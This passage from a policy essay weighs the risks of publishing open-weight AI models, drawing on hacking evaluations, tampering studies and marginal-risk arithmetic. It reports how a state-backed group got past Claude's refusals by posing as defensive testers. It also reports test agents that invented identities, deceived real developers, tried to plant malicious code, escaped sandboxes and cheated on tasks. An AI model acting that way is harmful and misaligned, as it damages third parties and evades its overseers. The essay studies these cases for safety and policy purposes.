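| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | Easier |
| A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network | Easier |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than an up-to-date network, though many real ones are no better |
| The network had no staff to deceive and no forgotten old machines | Harder than most real networks |
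| No human guided the model | Harder |
| The network used no cloud services | Unclear; most organisations rely on them |

The router error let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. But real networks contain mistakes too, and a good intruder looks for errors that the builders missed.

The lack of defenders in Zero Energy is a bigger reason for caution. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, the model scored 100% on short network-attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. The models have therefore improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden, and being noticed carried no penalty in Zero Energy.

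Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is in some tension with AISI's view that its results support a "Critical" rating under OpenAI's safety policy for both Astra models. Under that policy, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability, at least if a network without a security team counts as hardened. It provides little evidence about the first because it is one simulated company.

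Cheaper models have improved as well. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by XBOW, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws. XBOW found that mid-priced models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, could now do moderately complex hacking tasks that such models had struggled with six months earlier. These models are cheap enough to run many times, which sometimes lets them outperform a frontier model. At advertised prices, a full-length run on one of AISI's ranges costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. But repeated runs only help if the model has some chance of success. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress.

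None of these tests measures uplift in the strict sense, because AISI did not compare people attacking Zero Energy with and without a model. But when a model can complete an attack from one instruction, the user needs little skill. A novice who can set up the software and pay a few hundred dollars may be able to do what used to take an experienced team, as long as the target resembles the test and the model does not refuse.

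### Criminal and state use

The best-documented cases from 2025 involved closed models. In August, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, it reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The group got past Claude's refusals partly by pretending to do defensive testing. Anthropic detected both operations and banned the accounts.

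These cases show that hosted safeguards can fail, but not that criminals prefer closed models, because only a developer that hosts its model can see such misuse and report it.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used security-testing programs that direct a model through an intrusion. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks to these programs combined with either cheap, capable open models or people who illegally resell access to hosted ones. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Artex is only the program that directs the model, and Martin does not identify the model used in the Commission breach,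 so the breach is not evidence for or against open weights in particular.

The attacks were not sophisticated. According to the NCSC, they exploited no new weaknesses, the tools gave attackers nothing they could not already obtain, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change. The uplift still matters, because a criminal who can search a thousand companies for an old, forgotten password is more dangerous than one who can search ten, even if neither knows a new technique.

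It is less clear whether the total number of attacks has risen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November British officials had not yet seen a rise in the exploitation of flaws to match the surge in their discovery. AI-assisted attacks could have risen even if the total did not, since some attackers may have switched to AI tools.

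Models have also broken into real systems without a criminal directing them. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. This supports the misuse argument's claim that models can do harm on their own. A rule against publishing weights would not have prevented this, because the companies were running the tests themselves.

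### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that finds software flaws can help maintainers fix them and attackers choose targets. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which teams of AI agents searched 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents working separately found 21, while agents that shared information found 266.

Who gets the capability first therefore matters a great deal, because defenders who have it some months before attackers can find and fix many of the flaws that attackers would later have found. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Mythos for defensive work, is based on this idea. There are signs that this can work. The head of the NCSC said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received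 more than a thousand fixes in a month.

A security update protects only the people who install it. Releasing one can even help attackers at first, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million machines have a flaw and 100,000 of them can never receive the update. Of the others, owners update half of those still vulnerable each week. An attacker who strikes a day after the update comes out finds about 915,000 vulnerable machines, and one who waits four weeks finds about 156,000. If owners update twice as fast, the second figure falls to about 103,500. After six months, almost all the machines still vulnerable are ones that cannot be updated.

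AISI has found that open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by several months. That delay is long enough for most owners to install an update, if somebody has found the flaw and written the update. It helps much less with old factory controllers, medical equipment or cheap devices whose makers have gone out of business. Their owners have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet, and few will do either within months. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

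Even with equal access, attackers may find AI easier to use than defenders do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises a September blog post in which the NCSC's Dave Chismon makes this case. Automated systems are well suited to attack because an attack clearly works or fails, while defence often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a botched repair can shut down the systems it was supposed to protect. A person therefore has to approve defensive actions and answer for them, which slows defence down. Chismon thinks automated defence is not ready to be relied on, though he recommends starting with low-risk uses.

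His argument applies better to running a network than to writing software. A supplier can test a repair on spare machines before anyone installs it, and if a test that used to break the program no longer does, that is fairly clear evidence that the repair worked. Defenders should therefore gain a lot in finding and fixing flaws, and less in installing updates and responding to intruders.

Supporters of open weights can point out that everyone who runs a computer is a defender, whereas the defenders in biology are a short list of vaccine makers and health agencies. No AI company could vet all these computer users, and some of them cannot send their code to an outside firm. This argument for openness is stronger than any in biology. On the other hand, a few suppliers write the software that most people use, so giving them early access to a model protects many others. It does not protect a small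 company with its own programs, which would need either hosted access with safeguards or an open-weight model.

Delaying release makes most sense just after a jump in model ability, when attackers have nothing comparable and suppliers have a backlog of flaws to fix. The case for delay weakens as suppliers fix those flaws and other models catch up. It also depends on defenders using the time, since a six-month delay without repairs only postpones the attacks.

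### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Some flaws take years to repair, and a recent disclosure showed how companies might handle them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that secures the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so correcting code will not remove them, and users have to move to different methods. The companies recommend the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics, and do not share the flaws.

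The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the affected methods, their own techniques and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help develop such attacks. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

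Because the evidence was secret, people who had to decide whether to spend money on an urgent replacement could not check it for themselves. On 2 December the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, called for the change to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it and other US agencies declared that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how these seemingly mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger, while the price of Bitcoin plunged. Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by announcing a separate finding, a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards that independent cryptographers considered impractical.

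Warning defenders while withholding the techniques is still easier to justify than the alternatives. Publishing the techniques would have helped attackers at once, while most defenders would have needed years to respond. Without a warning, defenders would have had no reason to hurry. The drawback is that the warning also reveals to every rival that there is something to find.

It can only buy time, because others with similar models may repeat the discovery. Two companies reached their results separately, which suggests that the discovery depended more on the general ability of current models than on one researcher's luck, and the statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If a developer published the weights of a model this capable before the replacement was complete, anyone with enough computing power could look for the same weaknesses. Replacing the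 cryptography will not protect messages already intercepted and stored, because anyone who learns to break the old methods will still be able to read them.

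## Testing whether safeguards and control survive release

The second premise of the misuse argument is that safeguards fail once the weights are public. If this is true, tests of models with their safeguards off show fairly well what anyone could do with a published model. This premise has stronger evidence than most of the others.

### What a developer loses by publishing

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After the weights are public |
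|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Block many harmful exchanges | Users can switch them off |
| Monitoring | Shows patterns of misuse | Gone: the developer cannot see private copies |
| Identity checks and account bans | Keep out some users | Gone: nobody needs an account |
| Later fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | Ends access | Gone: existing copies keep working |
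| Hidden labels on AI-written text or images | Help others trace the output | Users can remove or avoid them |
| Trained refusals | Turn down many harmful requests | Stay in the file, but users can train them away |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Limit what it can help with | Stay in the file, and take more work to fill |

Companies that sell hosted access to open-weight models can run filters, but a user who objects to them can rent hardware and run the same model without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), comes from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models. It accepts most of these losses and advises developers to set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones.

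### Refusing and not knowing

Only the last two rows of the table describe safeguards inside the model itself. They differ because training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, a much smaller set of examples teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. A model that refuses a question about a dangerous virus usually still has the information. Refusing is a learned behavior that further training can change without removing that information.

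In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences against it. After each attempt to remove the safeguards, they scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). They counted an attempt only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model, including the five with defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of attack.

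A high score in this test means that the model complies, whether or not its help is any good. A small model without refusals may still know too little to be dangerous. Even so, the result means that a developer should give trained refusals almost no weight when deciding whether to publish a very capable model. Refusals may put off a casual user for a while, but as Tse and colleagues point out, one person who removes them can pass the altered model to everyone else. The largest models are a partial exception, since few people have the hardware to retrain or even run them, so the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-funded groups.

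### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If safeguards will not survive release, a developer can test whether the model is dangerous without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private copies of the larger version to do harm. The researchers assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

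The team easily removed the model's refusals. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the biology copy beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. The hacking copy improved only slightly and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

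OpenAI's safety policy rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking even after the extra training. OpenAI published the model. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since then, as the company had assumed they would.

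Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have found the model's full potential. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and someone might make the model more capable by teaching it the biology that OpenAI had partly held back. They also warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

The method is good, and other developers should copy it. But gpt-oss passed because it was not capable enough to be dangerous, and the test did not show that any safeguard had survived. The same test would have a very different result for a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

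### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more ambitious approach is to build a capable model that never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the same amount of text, some of them without documents related to biological weapons. They used a keyword search to find suspect documents, and for some versions they then used a small classifier to choose which of these to drop. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, many of them harmless. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

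The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of test about dangerous biology, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining.

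In absolute terms this is still a low barrier. The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Anyone who can start such a run can also extend it, as O'Brien and colleagues note. They suggest that good training material would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The dataset they used, together with related datasets and test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it covers only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Nobody has measured how much the need for good training material would hinder a group that includes a biologist.

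Another weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it has never learned. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. A published model with a search engine could therefore make up for some of what its developer left out. This may not help a novice much, since a person who can find a document can also read it, but a model can explain a difficult paper and combine it with others. An additional defence made the models worse at using such documents, but it failed when the researchers also retrained the models. None of the defences they tried withstood retraining and supplied documents together.

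The team also tried to teach some models false biology from fabricated documents, hoping this would interfere with learning the truth. The training gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It works less well for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Hacking ability is also hard to limit this way, because a model that can write and debug complicated programs has already learned much of what an intruder needs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful work, as hacking is to defending computers.

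Filtering out only part of the training data on a subject may do little to limit what a model learns about it. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found that the two did about equally well on biology.

Developers of biological design models rely heavily on filtering training data, as with the viruses left out of Evo 2's. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of ESM3-open also excluded a large set of viral proteins. The paper cites a study in which training Evo 2 on the missing viruses improved some of its risky abilities. That study had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it does not show how much of the lost ability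 came back.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes a more selective way of filtering data. It acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but considers it the safer option as long as safeguards added later are so weak. That is a fair judgement for biology, where the dangerous material is specialised and most users will never miss it.

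### Making retraining harder

Some researchers have tried to train models so that tampering fails or ruins the model, with poor results so far. Casper and colleagues note that developers of these defences often report withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack such defences, the best give way after several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The outside researchers' figures are more reliable because developers test their defences against attacks they have thought of themselves.

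Building in safeguards during pretraining may help. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. To bring a model of 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. That could matter a great deal if good text on dangerous subjects is scarce and expensive, but an attacker who can collect published articles would mainly need a longer training run.

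All these models are small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody has published a comparable experiment near that size. A larger model may fill gaps in its knowledge more easily from related material, or its abilities may be reduced more by what is missing from its training data.

### Modular training

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and one without, but pretraining a frontier model twice is very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. Most of the authors are from the company AE Studio, and two are from Anthropic.

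The method adds small modules to an ordinary model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, for example, the virology module is active and always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can later delete the module, leaving a model that behaves much like one never trained on the virology text.

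The researchers score a model on a subject by how much ordinary training it would take to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 0.6 means the model does as well as a normal one did after 60% of its training. In a trial with children's stories sorted by topic, a topic the researchers kept scored 0.99 and one they removed scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 under conventional filtering. A model can score well above zero on a removed subject because much of predicting any text is general knowledge of language, which the model keeps. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew.

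They also trained models with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The modular model did about as well as five separately filtered ones and took a fifth of the computation to train. Developers cannot expect to label every document correctly, so the researchers also tested both methods with half of the training text unlabelled. Scores on the removed subjects were then 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, so the modules removed more of the knowledge. This is because a filter lets unlabelled documents through to the whole model, whereas most of what the modular model learned from them still seemed to end up in the right module.

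Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights and keep the full version on its own servers for approved users. This is the most promising idea for making release safer, but the evidence is early. The largest model they tested had 5 billion weights. They measured how well models predict text, so a poor score on cybersecurity papers does not show that a model is bad at hacking. They do not know whether post-training would undo the separation. They also tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect that a more determined attacker would recover part of what the developer removed.

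### What a developer should show

Few developers publish evidence on these questions. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned some selection of training data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with results from tests of deliberate tampering, and none mentioned training to resist it. Some companies may have done more than they reported. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

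A developer that claims a safeguard will survive publication should be able to show at least the following:

- Results for altered copies of the model, made as dangerous as the developer can manage. A refusal rate for the version on the download page says very little.
- A description of the attacker it has in mind. Zhang argues that evaluators should state this before they begin. "Withstands 10,000 steps" could mean a serious obstacle to an amateur and a day's work for a company.
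- Results with search tools and relevant documents available, and with several methods of tampering, since a defence that stops one often fails against another.
- A comparison with a similar model that lacks the safeguard. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the model was never much good at the subject.
- Proof that the altered copies still work. Tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything and is too damaged to be of use, which makes the original look riskier than it is.
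- Attempts by outsiders who had no part in designing the defence, and enough time to make them.

Even all of this would show only that certain people failed with the methods available at the time. Training methods improve, and Casper and colleagues observe that fairly simple additions have raised models' abilities well above what was advertised. A developer therefore needs a wide margin between what it could get the model to do and what would be dangerous. Without such evidence, it is sensible to judge the model as if the safeguard did not exist.

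### Models with unintended goals

Misuse requires somebody who wants to do harm. Models can also pursue goals that neither their developers nor their users intended, which researchers call misalignment. They call it loss of control when such a model escapes effective human control.

Publication makes a misaligned model harder to correct. In a mild case of misalignment in April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with its published model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by late 2025, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer that found a serious fault in a published model could only issue a warning and a corrected file, and hope that people used it.

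Users can also change a model's goals by retraining it, on purpose or by accident. Retraining can improve a model's behaviour, and outside researchers with the weights can look for faults that its developer missed. But these improvements reach only the copies whose owners want them, and one badly behaved copy with enough ability and computing power could do harm that thousands of well-behaved copies would not undo.

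Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they consider because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They would add it if such evidence appeared. Z.AI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the best-documented cases of models acting against real targets on their own do involve closed models. The lack of such cases for open-weight models is weak reassurance, because nobody keeps central records of what these models do and until recently few of them could have caused much trouble on their own.

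### Closed models that attacked real targets

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran two hacking challenges 122 times with several models. It found that in ten of the runs an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps) acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Record reports that Mythos 5 invented online identities, sent deceptive emails to real developers and tried to add malicious code to a real software project. Nobody had told it to do this. The project's developer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

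The test conditions explain part of this behaviour. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters against hacking. It had also mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards less acceptable solutions. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid the models from deceiving people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that the researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident, according to The Record.

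Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes other incidents that summer, which had different causes. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic says a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet, although its testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. This happened in four cases. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told the magazine that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

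These incidents show that keeping the weights does not by itself keep a model under control. They also show that a developer with the records can search them for similar cases. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, though the activity had begun three days earlier. It then searched about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records and found no further cases as serious as the first four. Nobody could have searched this way if the same model had been running on thousands of private machines.

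In one case that favours open release, Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

### Whether closed models would give a warning

Some safety researchers worry less about open-weight models because closed ones are some months ahead. If dangerous behaviour comes with a certain level of ability, it should appear first in a closed model, whose developer can warn everyone before others release an equally capable open model. By then, well-controlled closed models might also help defend against badly behaved open ones. Events in summer 2026 give this argument some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, and AISI published its account about a week after discovering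 the problem.

The argument is reasonable for abilities. Once a closed model can break into a defended network, open-weight models will probably be able to before long. Behaviour is harder to predict. In a separate analysis of its hacking tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. It concluded that how a company trains its model has a large effect. A carefully trained closed model might therefore behave well and give no warning that an open-weight model of the same ability, trained by someone else, does not.

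A warning also has to lead to action, but the company that gives it cannot stop its competitors from publishing, and there is no agreement on what behaviour would be bad enough to justify stopping them. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies recognise limits on publishing frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them. Concordia AI and Z.AI have tried to supply part of such a procedure in their framework. It borrows warning signs for loss of control from an earlier framework, although it omits loss of control from its own list of risks, and no developer has to follow it.

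## Estimating how much danger a release adds

The third premise of the misuse argument concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, describes a broad consensus that people should judge an open release by how much it raises or lowers a danger compared with closed models and other existing technology.

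### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step method. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities and non-profits, and a few at organisations that publish or host open-weight models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The team tried the method on two dangers.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
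|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups, states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Estimate the existing risk without open models | Attackers had used automated search tools for years | Photo editors and face-swapping tools; one chat bot had made over 100,000 images |
| 3. List the existing defences | Layers of security; rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images |
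| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with one | Many real cases; users could tune a model to depict a particular person |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the same models | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools, and invest in them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

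Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws and considerable for fake images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had not completed all the steps. One study, for example, had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. They point out that an incomplete study may still be right, but it does not by itself show that open models add to the risk.

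The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. It depended on the balance between attackers and defenders not changing dramatically as models improved, which the hacking results of 2026 make doubtful. A developer therefore cannot reuse last year's estimate of marginal risk, because each estimate applies to one model at one time.

The estimate also isn't enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and can't deal with kinds of harm nobody has thought of yet.

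### A worked calculation

The estimate comes down to a multiplication:

added harm per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance with the best existing alternative) × harm per success

Suppose criminals try a certain kind of attack 100 times a year. With existing tools, 1% of the attempts succeed, and with the new model 3% would. Publishing the weights would add two successful attacks a year. If each costs its victims £5 million, the added harm would be £10 million a year.

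If the developer withholds the weights but another company publishes an equally capable model six months later, withholding prevents one attack. If defenders use those six months to fix the vulnerabilities the model could exploit, so that only 1.5% of later attempts succeed, they prevent another 1.5 attacks a year.

The delay deserves credit for that further saving only if defenders would not have done the work anyway. Over two years, the number of successful attacks would be as follows:

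| | Defenders do nothing | Defenders cut the success rate to 1.5% after six months |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes at once | 6 | 3.75 |
| The developer withholds, and an equal model appears after six months | 5 | 2.75 |

Withholding the weights prevents one attack in either column. It prevents 3.25 only if the repairs get done because of the delay. That is possible, since a software supplier with early access to the model can look for flaws without interruption, whereas after publication it might spend the same months dealing with break-ins. But publication can also frighten defenders into acting, and it gives the model to people no company would have invited to an early trial.

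The answer also depends on what counts as the best existing alternative. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. Suppose an equally capable closed model is already on sale, and its safeguards stop 80% of the criminals who try to use it. If those criminals still succeed 1% of the time, and the remaining 20% succeed 3% of the time, the average success rate is already 1.4%. Publishing the weights would raise it to 3%, adding 1.6 percentage points instead of two.

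A release can also change the number of attempts. If the model is so cheap that attempts double to 200 a year, successful attacks rise from one to six a year, so the release adds five.

For rare catastrophes, the harm from each successful attack matters most. Suppose there are two attempts a year to start a pandemic, a release raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%, and a success kills a million people. The release adds 400 expected deaths a year, and even a six-month delay would prevent 200 expected deaths. These attempts would kill no one in almost every year, so nobody could check the estimate against events.

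Assessors have decent evidence for only one of these quantities, the chance of success. Tests of models provide some evidence about it, in simplified conditions, but estimates of attempts and harm are mostly guesswork. Tse and colleagues propose that developers estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from four things: where people will use the model, who might attack with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the attack. They note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. An honest estimate would be a range, often wide enough to support either publishing the weights or withholding them.

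People who favour openness think such uncertainty should count in favour of release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025), a guest commentary, argues that risk depends on the probability and size of the harm and on how much confidence the estimates warrant. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence that the risk is unacceptable and that less burdensome measures would not reduce it enough. Its claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages no longer holds for hacking.

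The proposed rule would also treat an untested model as the safest, because it counts low confidence as low risk. The commentary partly fixes this by accepting that governments could, if necessary, require outside tests before release and a written account of the decision. This addition makes the rule much more reasonable, though someone still has to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

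### Small additions that accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases can add up unnoticed. In the earlier example, 1% of 100 attempts a year succeed. If five open-weight models then appear one after another and each raises that rate by half a percentage point, each release adds one successful attack every two years, which looks harmless. After the fifth, 3.5% of attempts succeed, and there are 2.5 more successful attacks a year than at the start. That increase might have caused an outcry if it had come from a single release.

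Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can compound into a substantial rise in the total. OpenAI's researchers had the same worry about their worst-case test of gpt-oss.

One remedy is to also compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools criminals had in January 2026, and set a limit on the total increase. But a fixed baseline doesn't show whether withholding a particular model would help. After four of the five releases, the success rate is already 3%, and withholding the fifth would prevent only one attack every two years.

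The right baseline therefore depends on who is deciding. A company acting alone cannot undo what others have published, so it has good reason to consider only the danger its own release would add. A government that can bind many companies should consider the danger added by all their releases together. Otherwise, five developers with equally capable models could each argue truthfully that their own release adds nothing because the other four are about to publish. All five would then publish, and attacks would increase.

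### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Withholding weights delays the danger for a time that depends on the capability lag, which is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. In July 2026 AISI published its first measurement of the lag in hacking ability, based on narrow tasks and simulated networks. On the narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. On the networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks after five months.

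AISI sums this up as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was released.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper, both on the simulated networks and on narrow tasks. AISI compared the cost of each pair of models on narrow tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could run more than 40 tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A measure of lag doesn't include price, although a low price may increase the number of attempts.

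AISI lists several limits to its measurement:

- It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.
- It has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and treats the network results as weaker evidence.
- The costs come from advertised prices, and actual costs may differ.
- The results are about hacking and say nothing about biology or other abilities.
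- The open-weight models had caught up with closed models from before the large jump of April 2026. Their progress does not predict how soon others will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result. It found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which again implies a lag of four months. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 was about equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months.

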